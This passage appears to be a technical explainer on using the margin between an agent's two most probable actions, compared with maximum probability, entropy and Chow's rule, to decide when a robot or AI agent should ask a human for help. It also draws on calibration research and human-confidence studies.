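# The gap between a policy's top two action probabilities as a signal of when to ask for help

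## What the margin is and how an agent uses it

The margin is the probability an agent gives its most probable action minus the probability it gives the second most probable. It helps the agent decide whether to guess or ask for help. For example, a household robot told to "walk through the doorway" in a room with two doors cannot tell from the words or its camera which door its user means. If the margin is near zero, the robot's top two actions are about equally probable, and a simple rule has it stop and ask a person. The same rule works for any AI agent that picks its next action from a list and assigns a probability to each item.

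The example of the two doors comes from *Just Ask* (Chi, Eric and colleagues, 2019), a study of simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. In the example, the user wants a wallet that is lying on a bed, and the robot sends a snapshot of its camera view to the user's phone and asks which door to take. Many of the directions in the study's data are vague. Some tell the robot to "walk a bit" without saying how far. Another mentions a bed at a point where the robot could enter more than one bedroom. A robot that cannot ask can do no better than guess at random there, however good its vision.

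### From logits to a decision

An agent's policy maps what the agent observes to a probability for each available action. In Chi and colleagues' robot, the policy is a neural network whose inputs are the written directions, a panorama of 36 views and a running memory of the steps so far. The robot can either move to one of the available nearby spots or stop. The number of available actions changes from step to step because obstacles block some of the 36 directions.

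For each action on the list the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes them add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

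Here zₖ is the logit of action k, pₖ is its probability, and n is the number of available actions. From there the rule is short:

1. Sort the probabilities from highest to lowest.
2. Subtract the second from the first. The result is the margin.
3. If the margin is below a threshold, ε, ask the helper and take the action the helper names.
4. Otherwise take the most probable action.
5. Observe the new situation and start again.

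Suppose the robot is standing in the room with two doors and has four actions open to it, with these (made-up) logits:

| Action | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| Right door | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.41 |
| Back to the corridor | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Stop | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The margin is 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09. If ε is 0.1, the lowest of the five thresholds that Chi and colleagues tried, the margin is below ε and the robot asks for help. If the helper answers "right door", the robot goes right, although its own first choice was left. Now suppose the directions had mentioned the left-hand doorway, and that this raised the logit of the left door to 3.4 and changed nothing else. The probabilities become 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01, and the margin is 0.64. The robot would then go through the left door without asking, even at ε = 0.5, the highest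 threshold in their experiments.

The threshold ε sets how readily the agent asks for help. At ε = 0 it never asks, because the margin cannot be negative. At ε = 1 it always asks, because the softmax gives every action some probability, which keeps the margin below one. Call the highest probability p and the second-highest q. Since the probabilities sum to one, q is at most 1 − p, so the margin p − q is at least 2p − 1. The margin can therefore fall below ε only when p is below (1 + ε)/2. An agent with ε = 0.1 never asks when its top action has a probability of 55% or more, and with ε = 0.5 the cut-off is 75%. A p below the cut-off does not guarantee that the agent asks, because even at p = 0.3 the margin can exceed 0.1 if the remaining 0.7 is spread thinly over many actions.

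The rule is appealing partly because it needs only the policy's action probabilities. Chi and colleagues applied it to an already trained policy without changing the training. The rule determines when to ask, but not what to ask. Their robot always asks which action to take next, and an oracle, a simulated helper that knows the right answer, responds. They left yes-or-no questions ("Shall I turn left?") and either-or questions for later work. An either-or question would suit the rule rather well, since the rule already identifies the two most probable actions.

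### Other scores an agent could use

Other measures of confidence can be used in place of the margin. Many come from research on classifiers, which pick a label for an image much as a policy picks an action. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) defines several of them.

The maximum probability score uses only the probability of the most likely action, and the agent asks for help when it is low. This is the standard baseline, and under Chow's rule it is the optimal score for rejecting doubtful cases if the probabilities are exactly right and all mistakes are equally bad. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign flipped. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely, so the agent asks when it is high.

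The logit margin is the difference between the top two logits, before the softmax. It equals the logarithm of p/q, so it depends only on the top two actions, whereas the margin also shrinks as other actions take more of the total probability. In the room with two doors, a logit margin of 0.2 corresponds to a margin of 0.09. If twenty other actions took most of the probability and left the favourite with 0.10, the same logit margin would correspond to a margin of about 0.02. This difference matters for a robot whose number of available actions changes as it moves.

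Energy is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the sum of the exponentials of the logits (some definitions put a minus sign in front). It depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy by 5 but doesn't change any probability, so the margin stays the same.

These scores can disagree about which of two situations is the more doubtful. Compare the room with two doors to a landing where the robot has one likely way on, with a probability of 0.50, and three unlikely ones at 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 (from logits of 2.0, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.86):

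| Score | Two doors | Landing | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.09 | 0.33 | Two doors |
| Maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | Level |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 1.00 | 1.24 | Landing |
| Logit margin | 0.20 | 1.08 | Two doors |
| Energy | 2.70 | 2.69 | Nearly level |

By its own probabilities, the robot is as likely to be wrong on the landing as between the doors, but with ε at 0.1 it asks for help between the doors and not on the landing. Anyone who prefers the margin to the maximum probability has to explain why the two situations deserve different treatment. This disagreement between the measures requires at least three actions. With only two, the margin is exactly 2p − 1, where p is the maximum probability, so the margin, the maximum probability and the entropy all rank situations by uncertainty in the same order. With suitable thresholds, the robot would then ask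 in the same situations whichever measure it used.

Two further kinds of score need more than one set of logits. One is disagreement, the extent to which models trained separately on the same task choose differently in the same situation. Disagreement and the margin can give opposite signals about whether to ask for help. When choosing between the two doors, every model may split its probability evenly, so the models agree and every margin is close to zero. Elsewhere, half the models may be sure of one action and half of another, so every margin is large but the models disagree strongly. Running several models at every step multiplies the computation, which is one reason Cattelan and Silva leave such ensembles out of their comparison.

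Novelty detectors measure how far the current situation is from anything the agent has met before, without considering the choice of action. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple one, in which the agent finds the most similar situation it has already visited and asks for advice if the distance to it exceeds a threshold. Such a detector would not trigger a request in a familiar room with two doors. It might well trigger one in a greenhouse if the robot had trained only in bedrooms and corridors, even if the policy's margin there was large.

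### Asking and deferring, calibration and ranking

Depending on the system, an agent with a small margin may ask or defer. Asking means requesting information, or the right action, from a helper and then continuing, as the robot at the doors does. Deferring means handing the decision itself to a person or a stronger model. Cattelan and Silva describe a classifier that defers by rejecting the inputs it is least sure of, so that a human specialist or an older system can handle them. The distinction is less clear when the helper's answer is the next action, as with Chi and colleagues' oracle, because the helper has in effect made that one decision. But the robot still controls the journey, and after a wrong answer it has to continue from somewhere it would not otherwise have been.

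A score can also be judged by its calibration or its ranking. A policy is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the actions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. A score ranks well if it tends to be lower for mistakes than for correct choices, whatever its numerical values.

An agent can have good calibration or good ranking without the other. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and is right 70% of the time. It gives its choice a probability of 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is very poor, but its ranking is perfect because the margin is 0.98 for every correct choice and 0.90 for every mistake. With the threshold ε at 0.95, the agent asks for help at every mistake and nowhere else, but with ε at 0.1 it never asks. A second agent, also right 70% of the time, gives its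 choice 0.7 at every step. Its calibration is perfect, but its ranking is useless because its margin is always 0.4, so no threshold can separate mistakes from correct choices.

So a rule that compares a score with a threshold depends on ranking. Calibration matters when someone has no record of the agent's mistakes and wants to set ε in advance by reasoning about what a margin of 0.1 should mean. Improving one doesn't reliably improve the other. Cattelan and Silva cite earlier work in which tuning a classifier for calibration made it worse at identifying its own errors.

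### Where the rule came from

Comparing the first and second choices is a much older idea than the household robots. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, a 1988 conference paper, Denker, Gardner and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories measured a network's confidence by comparing its most active output with the runner-up. They wanted this measure because sending a letter to the wrong place cost the Post Office far more than finding the destination another way when the machine gave up on a digit. Without rejecting anything, the system misread about 6% of the digits. When it rejected 14% of them, it misread 1% of the rest.

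A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the test explicitly. The system accepted a digit only if the strongest output was above one threshold, the second-strongest was below another, and the difference between them was above a third. Rejecting 5.7% of the test digits reduced the error rate from 3.4% to 1%. Reaching 1% on the handwritten digits alone, which were harder than the printed ones in the same test, required rejecting 9%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the group chose the thresholds on the test digits, and they do not show how much the difference threshold contributed by itself. The outputs were also not probabilities, since training pushed the correct one towards +1 and the others towards −1. Cattelan and Silva tentatively name this paper as the earliest practical use of the logit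 margin for rejecting doubtful cases. Denker and colleagues made a comparison with the runner-up a year earlier, but they do not say whether they used the difference.

Clouse (1996) took the step from labels to actions in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis about agents that learn by trial and error with a teacher available. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, call this work "Ask-For-Help" and reuse its 20 × 20 maze. As Amir and colleagues describe Clouse's rule, the learner asks for help when the difference between its action values is below a threshold. An action value is the learner's estimate of the total reward that will follow from an action. Unlike a probability, it has no fixed range, so a threshold makes sense only relative to the rewards available. Amir and colleagues set theirs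 at 30 for Pac-Man, where eating an ordinary pellet earns 10 points and a ghost earns 200.

Amir and colleagues also tested nearly the opposite rule, under which the learner asks when the difference is *above* a threshold (50), because a large difference marks a moment when a wrong move would do a lot of harm. Both rules made the learner improve faster than it did with no advice, and their results did not differ significantly. This somewhat complicates treating a small difference as a sign that the learner needs help. A learner's action values can be close because it does not know which action is better, or because the choice hardly matters. Action probabilities have a similar problem, since two doors into the same bedroom could also produce a small margin. Amir and colleagues expected weak decisions from the learner because its estimates are noisy early on. The best results came when the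 teacher watched constantly and stepped in to correct mistakes at important moments.

The margin in its modern form, as a difference between two probabilities, became common in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label for its training. In *Active Hidden Markov Models for Information Extraction*, Scheffer, Decomain and Wrobel (2001) tried to extract information from web pages with as little labelling as possible by having the program identify "difficult" words and ask the user about them. Later surveys credit them with margin sampling, which selects the example whose two most probable labels are closest in probability. The argument for it was that the maximum probability alone leaves out what is known about the second-best label. Margin sampling needs no threshold, because the program can compare a whole pool of examples and choose the one with the smallest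 margin. A robot in the middle of a task does need one, because it meets situations one at a time and must decide in each whether to ask for help.

Chernova and Veloso brought the decision to ask into that setting in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*. Their agent, learning to drive in a simulator, asked its teacher for a demonstration when it had low confidence in its choice of action. It needed fewer demonstrations than when the teacher decided what to show. Chi and colleagues later stated the rule in the form given above, called it "model confusion", and found that the more their robot asked, the more often it reached its goal. They expected a confident agent to give one action a much higher probability than the rest. They cite none of this earlier work on close calls, so they may well have arrived at the rule independently.

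## Theory: when a small margin is a good reason to ask

A question is worth asking when asking it does less harm than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. The margin measures neither harm, so a small margin is a good reason to ask only when it happens to track them. It tracks them exactly in a choice between two actions, but with more actions a smaller margin can accompany a weaker reason to ask. The best rule for an agent that asks "which action should I take?" uses the maximum probability instead.

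### Chow's rule

That rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who wanted machines to read the magnetic-ink digits on cheques. Two of Chow's papers, from 1957 and 1970, appear in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The 1957 paper starts with a machine that scores every possible character and makes no decision when the second-highest score exceeds a set fraction of the highest. This test for close calls came three decades before the zip-code readers at Bell Laboratories, but Chow described it as "not necessarily optimum" and set out to find the optimum rule.

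For an agent the derivation is short. Suppose that its probabilities are calibrated, that exactly one of the available actions is right, that every mistake is equally bad and that the helper always knows the right action. Count a mistake as costing 1 and a question as costing c, so that c = 0.2 means five questions are as bad as one mistake. Call the highest action probability p₁ and the second-highest p₂. The agent can do one of two things:

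- Take the most probable action. This is wrong with probability 1 − p₁, so the expected cost is 1 − p₁.
- Ask. The answer is always right, so the cost is c.

It should therefore ask when 1 − p₁ > c. The second-highest probability plays no part.

Chow's 1970 paper calculates c by dividing the extra loss from a rejection by the extra loss from an error, both relative to a correct decision. If a wrong turn wastes a minute of the user's time and answering a question takes 12 seconds, c is 0.2, and the robot should ask whenever p₁ is below 0.8. Under these assumptions, it should treat the room with two doors and the landing the same way and ask in both, since p₁ is 0.50 in each.

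Chow proved that, for the same number of rejections, no rule makes fewer errors than rejecting the cases with the lowest top probability, p₁. Each question prevents 1 − p₁ mistakes on average, so an agent with a fixed number of questions prevents the most mistakes by asking where p₁ is lowest.

Two other results from the 1970 paper also apply here. An agent that follows the rule is wrong in at most a share c of the actions it takes alone, because it never acts alone when the chance of a mistake is higher than c. Questions also have diminishing returns, since the first ones go to the most doubtful cases and may each prevent more than half a mistake on average, while the last ones prevent almost none.

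All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

### A helper who can be wrong

If the helper gives a wrong answer with probability q, the expected cost of asking is c + q, and the agent should ask when 1 − p₁ > c + q. With c = 0.1 and q = 0.15, the robot should ask when p₁ is below 0.75, compared with 0.90 for a perfect helper. Raising the helper's error rate has the same effect on the rule as raising the cost of asking by the same amount, and *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) accordingly interprets Chow's fixed cost as the known accuracy of an expert.

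A constant q is a strong assumption. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) dropped it in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, which studies cascades where a small classifier handles the easy cases and passes the rest to a larger one. They proved that the best rule is to defer when the larger model's chance of being right exceeds the smaller model's by more than c. The maximum probability alone is enough if the larger model is equally reliable everywhere, or if its advantage is biggest where the smaller model is weakest.

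A rule based on the robot's maximum probability can fail when the helper is a specialist. Suppose the robot's user knows the bedrooms well but has never been in the greenhouse. At the bedroom doors, the robot has a 60% chance of being right and the user 98%. In the greenhouse, the robot has a 30% chance and the user 35%. With c = 0.1, the robot should ask at the doors, where an answer adds 38 percentage points, but not in the greenhouse, where it adds five. The rule would have the robot ask in the greenhouse first, because its maximum probability is lower there.

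Jitkrittum and colleagues found a similar failure where the labels themselves are partly random. Both models can then only guess, so when the small model asks for help, the second guess is no better than the first. Directions such as "walk a bit" may present the same problem. If the person who wrote them has forgotten what they meant, a low p₁ correctly indicates doubt but is a poor reason to ask. The margin has the same weakness because it also contains no information about the helper.

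When there are several helpers, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) treats "hand over to helper j" as an additional action. If handing over carries no penalty, the agent hands over to the best helper when that helper's chance of being right in this situation is higher than p₁. The difficult part is estimating that chance for each helper.

### Two actions, and more than two

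With only two actions, the margin is 2p₁ − 1, so Chow's rule is to ask when the margin is below 1 − 2(c + q). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a perfect helper and c = 0.2. The classifier decides only when the probability of one class is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. These cutoffs correspond to a margin threshold ε of 0.6.

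Entropy gives the same order too. With two actions it is −p₁ ln p₁ − (1 − p₁) ln(1 − p₁), and its slope, ln[(1 − p₁)/p₁], is negative whenever p₁ is above one half. So as p₁ rises, entropy falls and the margin grows. (The equivalence also shows how reluctant a low threshold makes an agent. In a two-way choice, ε = 0.1 is the right setting only if c + q is 0.45, so that a question costs nearly half as much as a mistake.)

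With more actions the scores can give opposite orders. Suppose a robot with four available actions comes first to a fork and later to a crossroads:

| | Fork | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| Chance of a mistake | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The fork is more uncertain as measured by the margin, but the crossroads is more uncertain as measured by the maximum probability or the entropy. If the robot can ask only one more question and the helper will name the right action, it should ask at the crossroads, where the answer prevents 0.60 expected mistakes, compared with 0.50 at the fork. A margin rule with ε = 0.1 would have it ask at the fork.

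How far can the two scores drift apart? Let the margin be m and the number of available actions K. The upper limit on p₁ is (1 + m)/2, by the same reasoning that gave the cut-off for ε earlier. For the lower limit, note that each of the other K − 1 actions has a probability of at most p₂, which is p₁ − m. All the probabilities sum to one, so p₁ + (K − 1)(p₁ − m) is at least 1, and p₁ is at least (1 + (K − 1)m)/K. Together:

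(1 + (K − 1)m)/K ≤ p₁ ≤ (1 + m)/2

The maximum probability reaches the upper limit when only two actions have any probability, and the lower limit when all the rivals tie, as they do at the crossroads. These are the ranges for two margins:

| Available actions | p₁ when the margin is 0.1 | p₁ when the margin is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.33 to 0.55 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.19 to 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
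| 37 | 0.12 to 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.75 |

For a given margin m between the top two of K actions, the favourite's probability can vary over a range of width (K − 2)(1 − m)/(2K). This range is widest at small margins, which is where a rule with a low ε decides whether to ask. Chi and colleagues' robot could have at most 37 actions (36 directions and stopping). With that many actions and ε = 0.1, it could go ahead without asking when its favourite had a probability of only about 0.12.

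The margin and the top probability, p₁, lead to more similar decisions as the penalty for asking, c, gets smaller. With four actions and a perfect helper, Chow's rule switches from asking to acting at p₁ = 0.5 if c is 0.5, and the margin there can be anything from 0 to 0.33. If c is 0.2, the switch comes at p₁ = 0.8, where the margin must be between 0.60 and 0.73. An agent that asks readily will therefore ask in much the same situations whichever score it uses. The same is true of a policy that almost always puts nearly all its probability on two actions, however many are available.

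Some disagreements also do little harm. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a wrong decision about whether to defer raises the expected loss only by the difference between the expected losses of deferring and not deferring, which is small near the threshold. The harmful disagreements occur when there are many moderately likely actions, so that p₁ is low but the margin is fairly large.

### "This one or that one?"

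Chow's rule assumes that the helper will name the right action, whatever it is. A person may prefer a simpler question, such as "Left door or right door?" Suppose the robot offers its top two actions and the helper picks the right one if it is there. The answer raises the robot's probability of being right from p₁ to p₁ + p₂, so the robot should ask when p₂ is greater than the penalty for asking.

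That gain is 0.45 at the fork and only 0.20 at the crossroads. The margin ranks the two situations in the same order, while the maximum probability and the entropy both reverse it. If the helper can also answer "neither", the robot can move on to its third choice, which raises the gains to 0.48 and 0.40 without changing their order.

The chance of a mistake is the same in the room with two doors as on the landing, but an either-or question gains 0.41 at the doors and 0.17 on the landing. This is a reason to treat them differently. Whenever two situations have the same p₁, the one with the smaller margin has the larger p₂, so it benefits more from an either-or question.

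The margin is only a proxy for p₂. An agent with ten equally likely actions has a margin of zero, but asking about two of them gains just 0.10. An agent with probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 has a margin of 0.22, but would gain 0.38 by asking about the top two. The margin is a good guide to when to ask an either-or question only if the top two actions share most of the probability.

An agent that can ask both kinds of question could use the probabilities to choose between them. Suppose an open question carries a penalty of 0.30, because the person has to look around and work out an answer, and an either-or question carries a penalty of 0.05. At the fork, the net gain is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for the open question and 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 for the either-or question. At the crossroads, the net gains are 0.30 and 0.15. So the robot should offer two options at the fork and ask an open question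 at the crossroads. A small margin may well be more useful for choosing the form of a question than for deciding whether to ask one.

### Ties, action values and stakes

The argument so far assumes that exactly one action is right, but often several are. For example, a robot can go round a table on either side. If it learned by imitating people who went left half the time and right half the time, it will give each side a probability of 0.5. Those probabilities can be perfectly calibrated as predictions of what a person would do, but they badly underestimate the chance that each side is right, which is 1. The margin, the maximum probability and the entropy would all wrongly signal doubt.

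Adding the probabilities of interchangeable actions before comparing them would solve this. If both doors in the earlier example led into the same bedroom, "go into the bedroom" would have a probability of 0.91 and a margin of 0.84 over the next most likely action. But someone has to identify which actions are interchangeable, and a robot that already had information about where both doors led might not have needed to ask.

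Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, describe a tie of this sort in VPT, an agent that learned Minecraft from 70,000 hours of human play and then from practice. VPT usually begins by chopping down the nearest tree. The researchers found that it mistakes a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk if the villager stands still under leaves, then placed two such villagers at equal distances to its left and right. They illustrate the resulting probabilities as 40% for turning the camera left, 40% for turning it right and 20% for keeping it still, so the margin is zero. VPT samples its actions instead of always taking the most probable one, and in roughly 100 runs it went left about as often as right. It ignored both villagers in several runs, and in one it turned around and walked away.

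Which of two identical "trees" an agent walks to makes little difference if it wants wood, so asking whether to go left or right would waste the helper's time. The serious mistake was attacking a villager at all. With a single villager fixed in place, VPT punched it to death in about 30% of episodes. A helper who looked at the screen and answered "neither, those are villagers" would have helped, but only by luck, because the tie had nothing to do with the error.

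Jucys and colleagues also tried blocking any attack with a probability below 99%, because the probability of attacking is often above 99.99% in front of a real tree. (If attacking or not is a choice between two actions, this threshold is a margin of 0.98.) In this preliminary test, VPT left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through the grass. It had no helper to ask, so it couldn't carry out any attack below the threshold, including the ones it needed.

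A small margin can also mean that little is at stake. Some agents estimate an action value, Q, for each action and choose by applying the softmax to Q/τ. The number τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the agent favours the better action. With two actions whose values differ by ΔQ, the better one has the probability

p₁ = 1 / [1 + exp(−ΔQ/τ)]

and the margin, 2p₁ − 1, works out as

m = tanh(ΔQ / 2τ)

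The function tanh is zero at zero, rises almost linearly at first and then levels off towards one. The margin is 0.10 when ΔQ is 0.2τ, 0.76 when ΔQ is 2τ, and above 0.99 when ΔQ is 6τ. An agent with ε = 0.1 therefore asks only when the two values are within about 0.2τ of each other. These are the cases where the choice matters least by the agent's own estimates, since the wrong choice would lose at most about 0.2τ in value if those estimates are right.

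The estimates may be wrong, or they may be averages over very different possibilities. Suppose the right door is worth 100 because the wallet is behind it, the wrong door is worth nothing, and the robot has no idea which is which. Each door then has an expected value of 50. Now suppose instead that both doors lead to the wallet by a slow route, and each is certainly worth 50. A correct answer is worth 50 in the first case, because it turns an average of 50 into a certain 100, but nothing in the second. The action probabilities are identical in both cases and the margin is zero, so no score that depends only on those probabilities can distinguish them.

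Chow's rule can account for the stakes if someone supplies them. Let L be the loss from a mistake in the present situation and c the loss from asking a question, in the same units. The expected loss is L(1 − p₁) from acting alone and c + qL from asking, so the agent should ask when 1 − p₁ > c/L + q. Suppose the helper is perfect (q = 0) and a question takes ten seconds. If a mistake wastes 50 seconds, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 0.2. If a mistake breaks a vase that the owner would work 1,000 seconds to replace, the threshold falls to 0.01. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) generalizes the rule to any measure of loss, so that the model defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than c. A fixed threshold on the margin or the maximum probability makes sense only if mistakes are about equally serious in every situation.

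Research on teaching has addressed stakes more directly. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor studied a teacher that can advise a learning agent only a limited number of times. In Pac-Man and Mountain Car, where a weak car has to get up a hill, the effect of the same amount of advice depended on when the teacher gave it. One strategy is to save advice for important states, measuring a state's importance as the gap between its highest and lowest action values.

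With two actions, that gap is ΔQ, so an importance rule and a margin rule choose opposite moments. Amir and colleagues ran into this conflict when they tested both rules in Pac-Man and found no significant difference. With three actions, the rules can agree. A robot at the top of a staircase might have two safe routes around it, with values of 10 and 9.9, and a third action, with a value of −100, that sends it down the stairs. At τ = 1 the margin is 0.05 and the importance is 110, so both rules favour asking. But the low margin comes from the two safe routes, and the robot's own values already rule out the third action. Asking helps most when the stakes are high, which importance measures, and the agent doesn't know which action is the good one, which the margin measures imperfectly.

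### What people's confidence tracks

Psychologists have compared nearly the same scores to see which best describes how sure people feel. The leading theory, the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, is that confidence is a person's probability of having chosen correctly, which is the maximum probability. Most experiments offered only two options, where the margin would predict the same ratings, but Li and Ma (2020) used three options in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*.

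Li and Ma showed participants three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot. Participants imagined looking down on three groups of people in coloured shirts, said which group the black dot belonged to and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Li and Ma fitted three models to the choices and ratings, one based on the maximum probability, one on the difference between the top two probabilities and one on entropy. They compared the models by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better.

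The difference model fit best in all three experiments, which had 13, 11 and 11 participants. Its lead over the maximum-probability model, summed over participants, was 391, 541 and 100 AIC points, and its lead over the entropy model was above 1,100 each time. In the first experiment, when two clouds lay close together and the third was far away, people were least confident around the centres of the close pair, and only the difference model reproduced this. In the third experiment, participants learned the right answer after each trial. The lead was smaller there, but Li and Ma's simulations showed that the positions of the black dots could explain that. More of the dots fell far to one side, where every model predicts high confidence.

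They suggest that people may be reporting the chance that they made the best available choice, rather than the chance that it is correct. These two chances can differ widely. At the crossroads, the robot's favourite is twice as probable as any rival, so it is clearly the best available choice, but it is still wrong 60% of the time. At the fork, the favourite is more likely to be correct than at the crossroads, but the robot can barely tell whether it is the best choice.

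The distinction matters only if the probabilities are noisy, as Li and Ma's model assumes people's are. If every probability is off by less than half the margin, the favourite is still the favourite under the true probabilities. Jucys and colleagues saw something like this in VPT. They switched off 8,192 internal outputs of the network, one at a time, for each frame of a 300-frame recording. This had a meaningful effect on the probability of attacking only when that probability was not already close to 0% or 100%. So a small margin is a fair sign that a little more thought, or another look, could change the choice. It is weaker evidence that the change would help much. If the true probabilities were 0.46 for the favourite and 0.49 for the runner-up, switching would gain only three percentage points.

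Li and Ma also tried a model based on the ratio of the top two probabilities, whose logarithm is the logit margin. It did as well as the difference model in two experiments and slightly worse, by 51 points, in the third. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) had 60 people identify noisy handwritten digits from eight possibilities and used a neural network to model the evidence for each digit. Of the seven confidence models they compared, the best used the difference in raw evidence between the top two digits, before any conversion to probabilities. On average, it beat the model using the difference in probabilities by about 16 AIC points per person and the one using the maximum probability by about 81. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to this difference in evidence is the logit margin.

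The evidence is mixed. Shekhar and colleagues report that Comay and colleagues (2023), in another three-way task, got the best fit from the top probability minus the average of the others. Li and Ma point out that this score is the maximum probability on a different scale, but in Shekhar and colleagues' results the two versions are about 69 points apart. They should have fitted equally well if both used the same probabilities, so the difference presumably came from something else in the modelling, and the much smaller gap between raw evidence and probabilities should be treated with some caution. Shekhar and colleagues also object that Li and Ma's task had no objectively correct answer, but the third experiment did have one, because the black dot came from one particular group.

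None of this makes the margin a better detector of an agent's mistakes. Shekhar and colleagues think that softmax probabilities or entropy are probably more informative about a network's performance, because they use all the available information. They think the top-two difference may be a compromise that takes little computation and suits people.

Two studies from the same laboratory suggest that human confidence doesn't follow probabilities very closely. In *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024), raw evidence explained confidence better than probability did, even in two-way choices, where the margin and the maximum probability are equivalent. In *Probability versus Evidence* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2026), people judged which of three to five clouds had the most dots, and the difference in raw evidence between the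 top two options explained their confidence better than every other model in three experiments. When the clouds had more dots but in the same ratios, people became more confident but no more accurate. An agent that based its confidence on raw evidence in this way would ask for help less often in crowded scenes, even though its own choices there would be wrong just as often.

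## Calibration: whether the probabilities can be taken at face value

Chow's rule assumes that an action's probability is the chance that the action is right, but the softmax doesn't guarantee this. What the probabilities estimate depends on how the policy learned.

### What an action probability means

Suppose the wallet is behind the left door in 70% of homes and behind the right door in the rest, and nothing the robot can see tells it which. A robot that learns by imitation watches people who know where their wallets are, and 70 in 100 of them go left. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the action the person took, averaged over all the examples. If the robot gives the left door a probability p, the loss is

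−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is 0.76 at p = 0.9 and is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7. The robot therefore learns a margin of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the network reproduces the true frequencies.

A policy trained by imitation estimates how often the demonstrators chose each action. This frequency equals the chance that the action is right only if the demonstrators were right. If they all took the same wrong turn, the policy will give that turn a probability near 1 and never ask about it.

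Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for finding the wallet at the first door and 0 otherwise. If it goes left with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p = 1. The best policy therefore always goes left, with a margin of 1, although it is wrong in 30% of homes. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency in language models, where maximising the expected reward can put most of the probability on a single output. Rewarding only correct answers also encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain.

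Many methods add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. If the bonus is α times the entropy, the best policy is the softmax of the action values divided by α. The margin between two actions is then tanh(ΔQ/2α), the formula from the discussion of action values with α in place of τ. Here ΔQ is 0.4 times the reward for the wallet:

| Reward for the wallet | Entropy bonus α | Margin |
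|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The left door is right 70% of the time in every row. A robot with ε = 0.3 would ask in the first row and in none of the others, although it knows equally much in all of them. (An α of about 0.47 with a reward of 1 would give the imitator's margin of 0.40, but only by coincidence.)

The length of training matters too, because a policy usually starts with spread-out probabilities and sharpens gradually. *STARE* (2026) describes how entropy commonly falls as language models train longer with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, until their answers to the same question become nearly alike. According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), this fall may mean that the model has stopped making errors or that it has lost valid alternative solutions, and overall entropy cannot distinguish the two. A large margin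 after reinforcement learning could likewise have either cause.

Neither kind of training makes an action's probability equal to the chance of succeeding at the task. A low probability can also mean either that the choice is hard or that the request is vague, so Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has agents estimate these two sources of uncertainty separately.

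### Drawing a reliability diagram for the margin

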